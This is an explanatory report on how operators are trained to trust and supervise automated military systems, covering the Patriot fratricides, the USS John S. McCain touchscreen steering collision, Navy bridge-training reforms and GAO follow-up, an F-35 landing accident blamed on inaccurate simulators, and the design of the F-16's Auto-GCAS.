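Hawley and his co-authors repeatedly say that turning a novice into an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. That would be about 48 hours a week without a holiday. They take the number from a 1993 work by the psychologist Donald Norman, who applied it to any complex activity, and nobody seems to have derived it by measuring Patriot crews. Other researchers they cite put the figure at 10,000 hours. The 2006 report acknowledges that the answer depends on what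 "expert" means.

A comparison with similar jobs gives the argument more support. Hawley and colleagues estimated how long people trained before they qualified for each of these posts:

| Post | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

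American enlisted soldiers spent more than half of their schooling on maintenance, which left even less time for learning to fight an air battle. Israeli operators also took regular practical exams after qualifying and came off alert duty if they failed one.

The comparison shows that two organisations with comparable jobs thought eight or nine months was far too short, but not that they were right. The authors say that neither organisation necessarily has the correct answer, and they do not compare how often Israeli and American crews misidentify aircraft. The longer periods also include other duties and time spent waiting for the next course. It seems safe to say that the American crews were short of practice, but the size of the shortfall is a guess.

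The estimates also imply a lot of work for instructors. If half of the 5,000 hours go to simulated battles, and each battle takes four hours including its review, trainees would fight 625 battles. If each scenario can be used three times, instructors need more than 200 scenarios. They could reuse the scenarios with each new group, but someone would have to write them and keep them up to date.

### Training completed, objectives missed

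From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, the Army prepared a unit to test new Patriot software written to fix many of the faults exposed in 2003. This was a chance to train a unit differently, but Hawley and Mares, who watched the preparation, reported that the unit was completing its training events without meeting its performance objectives. Standards were inadequate, the reviews after exercises were poor, and instructors paid too little attention to the air battle.

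Hawley reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test that followed. He gives no rates, so we cannot tell whether they had become less frequent. The test also doesn't show whether adaptive training works, because the unit had not received it. It suggests that better software and a completed course were not enough to prevent fratricides.

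The Army's own evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided. The request to release the software still said that all was well with the system and mostly ignored the training problems. Hawley attributes this partly to the Army's rules. When a test exposes an equipment fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it, and evaluators follow the plan's progress. Evaluators can report a training fault to the commands responsible, but those commands do not have to reply. Hawley found that officials had for years dismissed problems with Patriot as training issues that someone would deal with later, and that mostly nobody had.

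The laboratory eventually tried its method on soldiers from a working Patriot unit. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a demonstration that combined simulators, new lessons and expert instructors, who corrected the trainees as they practised. He says the training performed well and was well received, but he gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, and his own team had helped to design the course. Units could later buy the extra simulators, but there was little follow-up on the method of instruction, which the team considered the most important part.

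By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right and had added more oversight of firing decisions. Training now included incidents similar to those of 2003, and instructors encouraged trainees to query Patriot's classifications and showed them how. Teaching trainees to query is the most relevant change for trust, because it gives an operator who doubts a classification an option besides accepting or ignoring it.

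However, Hawley found that the courses were not much longer, and that most of the changes were additions to the old curriculum. In tests of software upgrades, crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly in unscripted situations they had not trained for. One would expect this if the Army had taught crews about certain failures without making them more adaptable. But this is Hawley's summary, without counts, and crews generally do worse on surprises than on things they have practised. Counting errors in scripted and unscripted events, before and after the new training, would show whether crews had improved at both or only at scripted ones.

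These findings date from January 2017, and the Army may have changed its courses since.

### Crews who move on

Even a very good course does little for a unit if the people who take it soon leave. Before the 2003 war, the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the Patriot chain of command. In 2011 Hawley described the units as "very turbulent places". He attributed this partly to two ongoing wars, but to a considerable extent to the way the Army's personnel system normally worked. In 2017 he found that operators were still leaving their posts before they became truly proficient.

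Rotation also means that the Army needs more soldiers if it trains them for longer. Suppose a soldier spends 36 months with Patriot, including training. If qualification takes nine months, 27 months of useful service remain. If it takes 31 months, as it does for an Israeli officer, only five remain, and the Army needs more than five times as many soldiers to fill the same positions. To train crews to the Israeli standard, the Army would have to keep soldiers in the job longer, which a training school cannot arrange.

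Hawley and his colleagues point to Army aviation as a part of the Army that develops expert operators. Its commissioned officers go on to staff jobs and commands, while its warrant officers keep flying throughout their careers and become the experts. The laboratory's researchers thought air defence needed a similar approach.

A less demanding measure is to train people in teamwork, such as how to share information and back one another up. Hawley and Mares cite Army research on aircrews in which such training worked as well as keeping the same crew together. It might therefore make up for some of the damage that rotation does to teams, but it would not replace the technical knowledge lost when an experienced operator leaves.

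### Is reliable supervision too much to ask?

Hawley had criticized the Army's courses, but in 2017 he was also no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for the job of monitoring machines, because people do it so badly. He called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "in many respects" an "unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, further courses will mostly give the services a false sense of security.

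Kahn and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare Patriot with Aegis to show that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. They describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human. They conclude that organisations can reduce automation bias, although accidents remain possible, especially under stress.

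Patriot's history supports them on one point, that better policies could surely have prevented some of the overtrust. In 1984 the Army told crews to stay out of automatic mode, and by 2003 it was teaching them to trust the system without question. Although the software and missiles changed over those years, the Army chose to change its attitude.

The comparison with Aegis is weaker evidence about training because Patriot and Aegis differ in many other ways. For example, two people in a van conducted a Patriot battery's engagements, while an Aegis ship has a larger team. The Navy's record also doesn't show that putting humans first solves the problem, since the Vincennes and Gettysburg accidents both happened under that approach. The Gettysburg accident happened a month after Kahn and colleagues published their report.

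The Army made one attempt to borrow from the Navy. In the 2006 test, it tried a new battalion-level command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. It hoped that a larger team would understand the air battle better and still decide in time. But Hawley's team warned that poor preparation of the unit would undermine the evaluation. If an untrained crew does badly, evaluators can't tell whether the crew or the command post caused the problem.

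Hawley does not oppose highly automated weapons, and he thinks defence against a mass of ballistic missiles requires them. He notes that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, perform very reliably in complex and unpredictable conditions. These organisations study near misses, expect errors and let the people with the most expertise make decisions, whatever their rank. He thinks that Patriot units could learn from them, though with difficulty, and that in 2017 the units did not meet the same standard.

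These organisations have an advantage over Patriot units. An air traffic controller makes real decisions throughout every shift and soon finds out whether they worked. American Patriot units in Iraq made 11 engagements in total, so most operators can have had little or no experience of a real one. Patriot crews have to get nearly all their practice and feedback from simulation, so the quality of the scenarios and instructors matters more for them than it would in a control tower.

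In 2006, Hawley and his co-authors wrote that the risks of unreliable automation could never be eliminated but could be managed better through design and training. By 2017 he had changed his mind, after watching the Army decline most of the training they proposed. This is good evidence that the Army finds such reforms hard, but much weaker evidence that people cannot learn to supervise Patriot, because the Army never gave many crews the long training with extensive feedback and then tested them.

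His claim is most convincing for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had to sit through hours of quiet and then overrule a computer in under ten seconds. Training might make a crew more likely to ask the right question in that time, but it cannot give them much more time to answer it. The claim is less convincing for decisions that people can make in advance, such as which mode to use, when to keep launchers on standby and what everyone must check before readying them. The order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 involved decisions of this kind, and a better procedure and practice in following it could plausibly have prevented the accident.

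Moving decisions to calmer moments has drawbacks too. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which leaves the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement. This prevents what happened to the tactical director, but a crew too slow or too doubtful to consent will let a missile through. After the second accident, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, had gone further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain such permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. The batteries fired no more missiles during the invasion, and there happened to be no more ballistic missiles for them to stop.

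## USS John S. McCain: a touchscreen steering system and the US Navy's new bridge training

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the bow of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The destroyer's steering worked throughout, but a crew member had unknowingly moved steering control to the next console, and the crew thought the steering had failed.

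The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, announced its conclusions in a press release headed *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision* (2019). By then the Navy had begun to triple the hours its junior officers spend learning to drive ships. It also chose to replace the touchscreen throttles with physical ones, so it evidently didn't expect training alone to be enough.

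### Five places to steer from

The McCain's crew steered with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), which Northrop Grumman built to combine a ship's radars, digital charts, steering and engine controls on touchscreen consoles. According to the ProPublica journalists Miller, Rose and colleagues, a traditional bridge could have a dozen or more people on it, while the IBNS would let as few as three navigate the ship. The first destroyer to use it left harbour in 2011, and the McCain received its version in 2016.

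The McCain's crew could steer from four consoles on the bridge or from aft steering, an emergency station at the back of the ship, according to Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Safety Investigation into Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). Normally one sailor, the helmsman, controlled the rudder and the propellers from a console called the helm. In difficult waters, a second sailor could take over the propellers at a neighbouring console, the lee helm.

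The rules for transferring steering control between stations depended on the mode. In computer-assisted manual mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to complete the transfer. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without another's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The helm and aft steering also each had a red override button that gave that station control and took it from all the others.

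The ship had two propellers, each with its own throttle. When the throttles were "ganged", moving one moved both. Otherwise, a sailor could slow the left propeller alone, which turned the ship left.

### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

The table combines times from Miller and colleagues, the Singapore investigators, Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History* and an article in *Professional Mariner* that quotes the NTSB report. The officer of the deck is in charge of the ship's safety and navigation during a watch.

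| Time (a.m.) | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.36 | The captain ordered the steering into backup manual mode | He thought this gave him more direct control |
| 5.19 | The captain ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles, because the helmsman was struggling to manage speed and steering together | The helmsman would keep the steering |
| 5.20:39 | The steering moved to the lee helm and changed to computer-assisted mode | The sailors thought they were moving only the throttles |
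| About 5.21 | The helmsman announced a loss of steering, and nobody pressed the override button at the helm | The officer of the deck thought the steering was still in backup manual mode, and the helmsman thought the button would send control to aft steering |
| About 5.22 | The captain ordered a reduction to 10 knots, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller | The lee helmsman thought the throttles were ganged |
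| 5.23:01 to 5.23:27 | Aft steering took control, lost it to the bridge and took it back | A sailor on the bridge thought the override button there would send control aft |
| 5.23:58 | The ships collided | Some sailors below thought the ship was under attack |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter the current. When the steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The lee helmsman could have corrected this, but he didn't know he had control of the steering. Each man's screen showed which station had control, in a small box of green text not much bigger than ordinary print.

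Investigators never established who transferred steering control between consoles. The three sailors at the consoles all denied touching any control that would have done it. The NTSB thought someone had probably used the lee helm console to take control of the steering, which backup manual mode allowed.

The call of "loss of steering" also interrupted the transfer of the throttles. The boatswain's mate of the watch, a more senior sailor who supervised the two helmsmen, had moved only the left one to the lee helm. Someone moved the right throttle afterwards, but the two were no longer controlled together. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a box to link them, but the ship's logs showed that they stayed separate. When he obeyed the order to slow down, the left propeller's ordered speed fell to 44 revolutions a minute and the right stayed at 87. At 5.21 the ship was turning at about a quarter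 of a degree per second, and by 5.23 it was turning twice as fast.

Moving only one throttle was a mode error, since it is the correct way to slow a ship when the throttles are ganged. The error also made the original problem harder to diagnose. The captain saw the rudder at zero while the ship swung left, and he and his second in command kept looking for a fault in the steering.

The NTSB concluded that pressing the override button at the helm would have restored steering and probably avoided the collision. This was the first step in the ship's emergency procedure. The officer of the deck skipped it because the button's full name was "emergency override to manual" and she thought the system was already in backup manual mode. In fact, the mode had changed when steering control moved. She also seems not to have known that the button would return control to the helm.

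When aft steering took over, the rudder swung about 33 degrees to the left, towards the tanker. Sources differ about why. The Singapore report describes the movement as a test that the steering worked, while the Naval Safety Command says the aft wheel was already in that position. The NTSB calls the movement inadvertent.

### The captain's distrust

Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the captain, did not trust the IBNS much. His engineers had described it as "unstable" in March, and it raised alarms 63 times in August. Most of the alarms were about the steering, and most were false or quickly fixed. On the night of the collision, he ordered backup manual mode about a minute after another false alarm.

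His low opinion of the system's reliability seems fair, given how often it raised alarms. But he didn't know that backup manual mode removed a protection against accidental transfers. He distrusted one part of the system, so he relied on another part that he understood less well. Teaching him to trust the IBNS more, or to trust it less, would not have corrected this mistake, but a short explanation of what each mode did might have. Lee and See's requirement that trust be specific to a function or mode fits this case well.

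Other captains shared Sanchez's preference. He had discussed the IBNS with two of them in Japan, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the Navy and NTSB reports, notes that backup manual mode was common on similar destroyers, although the written guidance named computer-assisted manual as the normal mode. So captains had learned a habit from one another that contradicted the guidance, and for some time it had apparently done no harm.

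After months of false steering alarms, the crew on the bridge were probably also more inclined to believe that the steering had finally failed. Neither inquiry measured this, but it would help explain why nobody spent those three minutes asking which console had control.

### Who had taught and qualified the crew

The chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the IBNS told a court that he had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction himself. The U.S. Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his second in command, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency.

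Soule's digest gives the experience of the people on watch:

- The officer of the deck had qualified three weeks before the collision.
- The conning officer, who gives the orders to the helm, had received her or his commission in June and stood a first watch in that role six weeks before.
- The helmsman had enlisted in February, joined the ship in late May and qualified seven weeks before. He told ProPublica that he had steered alone only six times.
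- The lee helmsman had joined in late May and qualified eight weeks before.
- The boatswain's mate had joined on 21 May, and the captain signed his qualification card that day.

To qualify, a sailor completed a checklist of tasks for the post, and someone already qualified signed off each one. The McCain's checklist did not require sailors to transfer steering or thrust from one console to another. The helmsman and his shipmates could therefore qualify without ever showing that they could do the task that went wrong. The helmsman remembered practising the split between helm and lee helm only once or twice.

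Studying the manuals would not have helped them much. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to shift steering between bridge consoles. The technical manual did not explain how to gang the throttles or what the "ganged" sign on the screen meant, and the copy on board was three years out of date.

Better-trained sailors might still have struggled that morning, because the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24. The NTSB judged that the lee helmsman was acutely fatigued. Sanchez had wanted his crew to sleep longer, so he put off calling the larger team that normally guides a ship into port, against the advice of several of his officers.

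### Sailors on loan from a cruiser

The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate belonged to the cruiser USS Antietam, which had run aground near Yokosuka earlier that year. While it was under repair, the Navy lent some of its sailors to the short-handed McCain. The Antietam had no IBNS, and the Naval Safety Command describes the cruiser's control console as "very different".

The Antietam sailors had steered a warship before, but on different equipment, and this kind of experience carries over unevenly. A driver who switches to a car with the indicator on the other side of the wheel can still judge a gap in traffic, but may turn on the wipers by mistake for the first week. The sailors would have brought with them the orders, the rules of navigation and the feel of a large ship, but would not have known which menus moved a throttle or that a transfer could separate the two throttles.

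The clearest evidence that familiarity misled anyone concerns the people who certified the Antietam sailors, whose ignorance was less obvious than a complete beginner's would have been. The chief petty officer passed these sailors without proper training because they were already qualified on their old ship and the McCain was busy. The boatswain's mate said that other chiefs "just kind of went through it a little bit" with him. The captain then put a man who had never worked with the McCain's bridge equipment at sea in charge of two less experienced helmsmen.

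It is less certain that habits from the cruiser caused any particular error. The lee helmsman may have expected the throttles to stay together because they had done so on the Antietam, but he told investigators only that he thought he had linked them. Many sailors on the McCain misunderstood the red button, including the helmsman, who had never steered another ship, so that error at least probably came from poor instruction or an unclear design.

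The difficulty also affected sailors who were not on loan. Northrop Grumman kept improving the IBNS, so the controls could differ between two destroyers with nominally the same system. The Naval Safety Command now teaches this as "configuration variance" and compares it to the difference between two versions of Windows. It warns that a qualification on one version may not prepare a sailor to operate another safely. To act on that warning, a service has to record which version each sailor learned and check again when either the sailor or the software changes.

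### What the Navy changed

Around the end of 2017, the Navy sent every destroyer new instructions about the IBNS. The instructions warned that crews could transfer control by accident or lose track of which station had it, and required one sailor to steer and another to control speed whenever the system was in use. Sanchez had ordered the same division of labour, but in heavy traffic and without planning it. In autumn 2018, the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls.

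The larger reforms concerned officers. The McCain accident was one of four serious accidents in the Pacific in 2017, and two months earlier the destroyer USS Fitzgerald had lost seven sailors in another collision. Navy reviews of the four accidents found weaknesses in how officers learned to drive ships. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set out the new courses in GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019):

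| Course | Length | Ship-driving hours before the collisions | Ship-driving hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Division Officer Course | 9 weeks | 113 | 126 from January 2019 |
| Junior Officer of the Deck | 4 weeks | None | 158 from June 2019 |
| Officer of the Deck Phase I, replacing the Junior course | 6 weeks | None | 241, planned for June 2021 |
| Officer of the Deck Phase II | 3 weeks | None | 102, planned for June 2021 |
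| Advanced Division Officer Course | 5 weeks | 61 | 77 from January 2019, then 66 once Phase II began |
| Total | | 174 | 361 in 2019, 535 planned for 2021 |

New officers take the basic course and then Phase I before joining their first ship. Phase II and the advanced course come after their first tour. The Navy planned simulator centres in San Diego for June 2021 and in Norfolk for January 2023, and expected to spend about $467.5 million on the whole programme by 2025. Phase I was evidently running by early 2023, when the Navy was asking officers back from their first ships how well the course had prepared them.

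Some of the new training restored what the Navy had cut. In 2003, the Navy replaced a six-month classroom and simulator course with software that new officers studied aboard their first ship, saving about $50 million a year. It went back to classrooms in 2010. Under the 2021 plan, an officer would still spend only 15 weeks in the basic course and Phase I before going to sea, compared with the old six months, though the older course may have covered more than ship-driving.

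From September 2018, officers also had to record each watch and simulator session in a logbook. The Navy set up ten checks of ship-handling and related skills over an officer's career, and made an existing check harder. Officers who wanted to command a ship could previously retake a ship-handling test as often as they needed. In 2018 the Navy limited them to three attempts, and five of the 256 officers who took the test failed to qualify for promotion to command.

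Most of the new training hours went to officers, but the sailors who mishandled the consoles on the McCain were enlisted. The courses could still have helped on the McCain, because officers chose the steering mode, ordered the transfer in traffic and skipped the override step. But an officer who handles a ship very well in a simulator will not necessarily know what the red button does. The instructions sent to the destroyers addressed that problem more directly, though nobody appears to have published a test of their effect.

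### What the inspectors found in 2018

From January to March 2018, the Navy checked 164 officers who had recently qualified as officers of the deck on their first ship. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command assessed each one. They found significant problems in 29 officers (18%), some concerns in another 108 (66%), and neither in the remaining 27 (16%). Navy officials said the 29 probably should not have been qualified, partly because they broke basic rules of ship-driving.

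Ships' captains had certified all 164. The Navy gave captains a list of experiences that candidates needed, but no common standard for how well they had to perform. In one of GAO's group discussions, officers said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea. GAO's interviewees did not represent the whole fleet, but the inspectors' results suggest that the McCain was not unusual in granting qualifications too easily.

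By July 2019, the Navy had given the same test to 38 more officers, and GAO reported that their skills were no better. The Navy told reporters of some progress in the same month as GAO's report, according to NOSI's *Navy Says JO Ship-Driving Skills Show Modest Improvement as GAO Raises Questions* (2019), a repost of a USNI News story.

The results from the 38 officers cannot show whether the new courses work, because all 38 had trained in 2017, before the courses changed. At most, the results suggest that two years of official attention to safety did not improve skills by itself, and even that is uncertain with so small a group. If the share of officers with significant problems had halved, about three of the 38 would have had them. But even if skills had not changed, a group of 38 would include four or fewer such officers about one time in six. The test could therefore easily have missed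 a large improvement.

The Navy also tested 18 students who had taken a trial version of the Junior Officer of the Deck course and had never been to sea. GAO says only that "in some cases" they outperformed qualified officers with more than a year of sea experience. This is encouraging and is the closest thing to a direct test of the new training. But the group was small, and skills that are fresh at the end of a course may fade over a year of other duties.

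### Can the Navy tell whether the courses worked?

Navy officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the training had improved commanding officers' ship-driving, because officers need about 16 years to reach that post. GAO thought it was wrong to wait for this group, because junior officers do most of the ship-driving and most leave the surface fleet before they could command a ship.

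GAO had raised a similar problem in 2010, when it asked the Navy to measure how training affected officers' performance. The Navy agreed and did not do it. In 2019 GAO made four recommendations, and the Navy accepted them all. The updates to GAO's *Navy Readiness* record what followed:

| GAO's recommendation | What the Navy did |
|---|---|
| Ask officers across the fleet about their training | Introduced three regular surveys between October 2022 and February 2023 |
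| Keep testing officers of the deck in the same way | Completed a second fleet-wide round in April 2020, then switched to the ten career checks, all in place by March 2022 |
| Give captains standard criteria for qualifying officers | Issued criteria in December 2019 and further guidance in 2020 and 2021 |
| Analyse the logbooks | By February 2024, had compared the logged experience of more than 1,400 officers with their results in skill checks |

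The switch to career checks makes the reforms much harder to judge. The first graduates of the junior course finished in July 2019, so few of them can have been qualified in time for the April 2020 round. GAO calculated that Phase I graduates would not complete a first tour until about the middle of fiscal year 2024, and the Navy planned to have dropped the 2018 test by then. GAO warned that results from the new checks would not be comparable with the 2018 figures, because the content and difficulty might differ and a failure could now harm an officer's career. A higher pass rate could therefore reflect an easier test rather than better officers.

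The Navy could remedy this simply by giving the 2018 test to another 164 recently qualified officers, chosen in the same way. If the share with significant problems had halved, a sample of that size would have about a two-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant drop at the usual 5% threshold, and a larger sample would have a better chance.

The logbook analysis can instead show whether officers with more practice perform better, which could help the Navy decide how to divide time between simulators and ships. But captains may give more practice to promising officers, and the analysis can't easily separate that from the effect of practice. In 2019, some officers also told GAO that they or their colleagues filled in the logbooks inconsistently or not at all.

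GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), a separate report on officers' careers, found that after ten years 33% of surface warfare officers were still in their branch, compared with 45% of officers in similar branches. American surface officers are generalists who rotate through different jobs on a ship, but in GAO's survey they favoured specialised careers by four to one. Many junior officers compete for time at the helm, including some who will later move to other branches. As with Patriot crews, a longer course helps less if its graduates soon leave or seldom practise.

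GAO made seven recommendations in that report. By December 2024, the Navy had carried out three, including a yearly evaluation of officers' careers and training that it began in December 2022. The other four were still open, and GAO was waiting for updates. The open recommendations included studying whether the Navy commissions more officers than its ships can train and trying out a specialised career path.

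None of these measures concerns trust in automation. The 2018 test covered navigation systems, traffic rules, teamwork and ship-handling, and an officer could improve at all of them and still misread an IBNS alarm. To test reliance, researchers would put crews on the same consoles and, without telling them, sometimes transfer steering control to another console and sometimes make the steering fail. The crews would have to work out which had happened before responding.

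### Training against redesign

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, "which resulted in insufficient training and inadequate bridge operating procedures", and did not include the touchscreens. But the board's 27 findings, which PassageMaker reprinted, state that the design of the touchscreen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". Only one of the board's seven recommendations was directly about training. In it, the board asked the Navy to make helmsmen, lee helmsmen and boatswain's mates prove that they could use every function of the system, including transfers. The others covered steering modes, radio use, design standards, two sets of written instructions, and rest.

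The Navy blamed its people more than its equipment. A spokesman told ProPublica that there was no single cause, and cited complacency, overconfidence and disregard for the rules of watchkeeping. Some evidence supports this view. The officers had displays of propeller speed that the NTSB could read from almost anywhere on a similar bridge, but for over a minute nobody noticed that the two speeds differed. Other destroyers had also used the IBNS for years without a major accident.

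However, that record is less reassuring than it sounds, because crews could have confused the controls many times in open water, where a ship can wander off course for a minute without hitting anything. The Navy wrote in its own review that the system had "known vulnerabilities" when crews shifted steering and thrust. Paradies (2019), writing for a company that sells accident-analysis methods, reports that the NTSB found the console's propulsion controls and steering-transfer menus below the Defense Department's human-factors standards. Those same controls and menus had confused the McCain's crew.

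With physical throttles, a sailor who pulls back one of two levers can feel that the other has not moved, and a supervisor can see it. The NTSB, quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, said that mechanical throttles give an operator "immediate and tactile feedback" that a touchscreen lacks. Gizmodo reported that Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said that fleet surveys showed a strong preference for mechanical controls and that the Navy had made the helm "overly complex".

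Physical throttles would have made the mismatch between the propellers much easier to notice, but they would not have stopped the steering from moving to the lee helm, which happened first. To prevent that, the crew needed a clearer display of which station had control, or a system that always required both stations to agree to a transfer. Staying in computer-assisted mode, which the ship already had, would have ensured this agreement. The captain's decision to rearrange the controls in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes was a matter of judgement, and neither levers nor displays would have prevented it.

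Design and training therefore overlap less as remedies than the debate over them suggests. Design works best against slips such as moving one throttle instead of two, because a tired sailor can make these even after good training. Design changes also stay with the ship when the crew leaves. Training is more useful for deciding when to change modes or whether to believe an alarm. It was also the only remedy available quickly, because the Navy could send out new instructions within months but needed years to refit its ships.

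In December 2019 the Navy planned to install physical throttles and simpler touchscreens on new destroyers and to refit 32 existing ones over the next seven years, which would mean finishing around the end of 2026. That schedule required four or five refits a year, but the Navy had installed the original IBNS on only three or four ships a year because it had to wait for each destroyer's long maintenance period. Any destroyer still waiting for its refit depends on its crew knowing how to work the controls that confused the McCain's crew.

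## US Air Force fighters: a 2020 F-35 landing accident and trust in automatic collision avoidance

On 19 May 2020, an F-35A fighter landed too fast at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, bounced and crashed. The pilot ejected and survived. Air Force investigators blamed both the speed and the flight-control software, which worked against the pilot after the bounce. They listed poor simulator training as a contributing factor. Patriot crews and the Navy's new officers also get much of their practice in simulators, so it matters what people learn from a simulator that behaves differently from the real machine.

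The Air Force also introduced a useful system that pilots did not want, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Researchers interviewed and surveyed pilots around the time it entered service, so there is direct evidence of the pilots' opinions. After the accidents, by contrast, investigators had to reconstruct what the crews had believed.

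### Landing at 202 knots

With speed hold, the pilot chooses a speed and the aircraft adjusts its engine power to maintain it, like cruise control in a car. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Eglin pilot set 202 knots for the landing, 50 knots too fast, and that the approach angle was too shallow.

These two errors are probably connected. A wing's lift rises with the square of its speed, so at 202 knots it produces about 77% more lift than at 152 knots if it meets the air at the same angle ((202 ÷ 152)² ≈ 1.77). To descend at the higher speed, a pilot has to keep the nose lower. The jet then reaches the runway fast and flat, and a small rise of the nose is enough to lift it off again.

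Speed hold did what the pilot had set it to do, so a general warning that automation can fail would not have helped. The pilot may have expected the jet to slow down for landing by itself, which would be a mode error, or may have forgotten the setting, which would be a memory lapse. Checking the airspeed would have revealed either mistake, but the board also cited problems with the jet's oxygen system and with the helmet-mounted display, which projects flight data onto the pilot's visor. Both problems could have made a pilot less likely to notice the speed.

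After the bounce, the main problem was the software. An F-35's control stick has no mechanical link to the tail. The pilot requests a movement with the stick, and a computer calculates how to move the control surfaces to produce it. The board found that the pilot's efforts to recover were apparently correct but that the tail surfaces conflicted with them. The Air Force attributed the conflict to a previously undiscovered anomaly in the control logic.

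The board also thought the pilot knew too little about that logic, which seems only partly fair. A pilot can learn that the computer combines the stick's movements with its estimate of what the aircraft is doing, and that the two may conflict after a bounce. But no pilot could have learned about an anomaly that the Air Force hadn't discovered. Better communication would have helped much less at Eglin than on Patriot, where the Army's own tests had revealed the misclassifications and the Army failed to tell its crews.

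### Practice on an inaccurate simulator

The board found that the F-35 simulator did not accurately reproduce how the aircraft behaved in this kind of landing. Simulators use equations to predict how an aircraft will respond, and engineers can check those equations against recordings of real flights. But they have few recordings of an F-35 bouncing after touching down at 202 knots. Simulators therefore tend to be least reliable in dangerous situations, which are also where pilots need them most because they can't safely practise those situations in the air.

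A trainee who repeatedly recovers from a bounce in a simulator with the same stick movement will eventually make that movement automatically, which is usually the aim of such training. If the real aircraft reacts differently, the practised movement doesn't help. The pilot naturally concludes that it was too small or too late, and makes a bigger one. By the time the pilot suspects that the aircraft is the problem, there may be no time left to do anything except eject.

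More practice makes this worse. A trainee who recovers from 60 simulated bounces in a row has good grounds for thinking that recovery in the simulator fails less than once in 20 attempts, since a one-in-20 failure rate would produce such a run only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if the real aircraft fails to recover half the time, the 60 repetitions have made the trainee more confident in a false belief, while someone who had never practised the bounce would know that they didn't know what would happen.

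An examiner would struggle to detect this form of overtrust. The trainee passes every test in the simulator because the simulator and the trainee's beliefs contain the same error. The instructors learned on the same equipment, so they would probably give the same wrong answer.

Engineers can reduce the problem by correcting the equations after an accident and by having the simulator run the aircraft's actual control software instead of an imitation, which might also expose an unknown fault. Instructors can also tell trainees which situations nobody has checked against real flights, which is close to what Hawley's team wanted for Patriot crews. This takes little effort, and a pilot who knows that the bounce is one of those situations has a reason to abandon a fast approach before touching down.

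Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the Air Force did any of this. Its accident investigation boards publish reports on causes but do not normally recommend remedies. A separate safety investigation does that, and the Air Force keeps much of it confidential so that witnesses will speak freely. After the McCain collision, by contrast, the NTSB published its recommendations and GAO spent years checking on the Navy's new courses. The public can read that the simulator training was ineffective in the Eglin case, but not whether later F-35 pilots have more accurate expectations.

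### How Auto-GCAS decides to act

According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), the leading cause of F-16 fatalities is "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can make a pilot pass out, and a conscious pilot can lose track of which way is up. Earlier systems sounded a warning, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to one and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly. These systems were also prone to false alarms.

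Auto-GCAS flies the recovery itself. In outline, it works like this:

1. The computer works out the aircraft's position, speed and direction.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now.
3. It compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights.
4. If the aircraft can still wait and clear the ground, the computer does nothing. If not, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity.
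5. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

The developers had to decide how long the computer should wait before pulling up. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team used time, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Height can be misleading. An F-16 flying level at 500 feet over a plain may be safe, but one diving at 60 degrees and 500 knots loses about 730 feet every second. At 5,000 feet, the diving aircraft is less than seven seconds from impact, and the pull-up will use much of the remaining height.

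To find the right time for an automatic recovery, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The researchers compared these pull-ups with the last moment when a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground, and called the gap the "nuisance budget".

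Suppose, for illustration, that pilots always pull up at least two seconds before the last possible moment. A system that acts 1.5 seconds before that moment will save an unconscious pilot and never interrupt an alert one. A system that acts four seconds before it will be safer in theory, but it will repeatedly take control from pilots who know what they are doing. Those pilots may switch it off and lose its protection.

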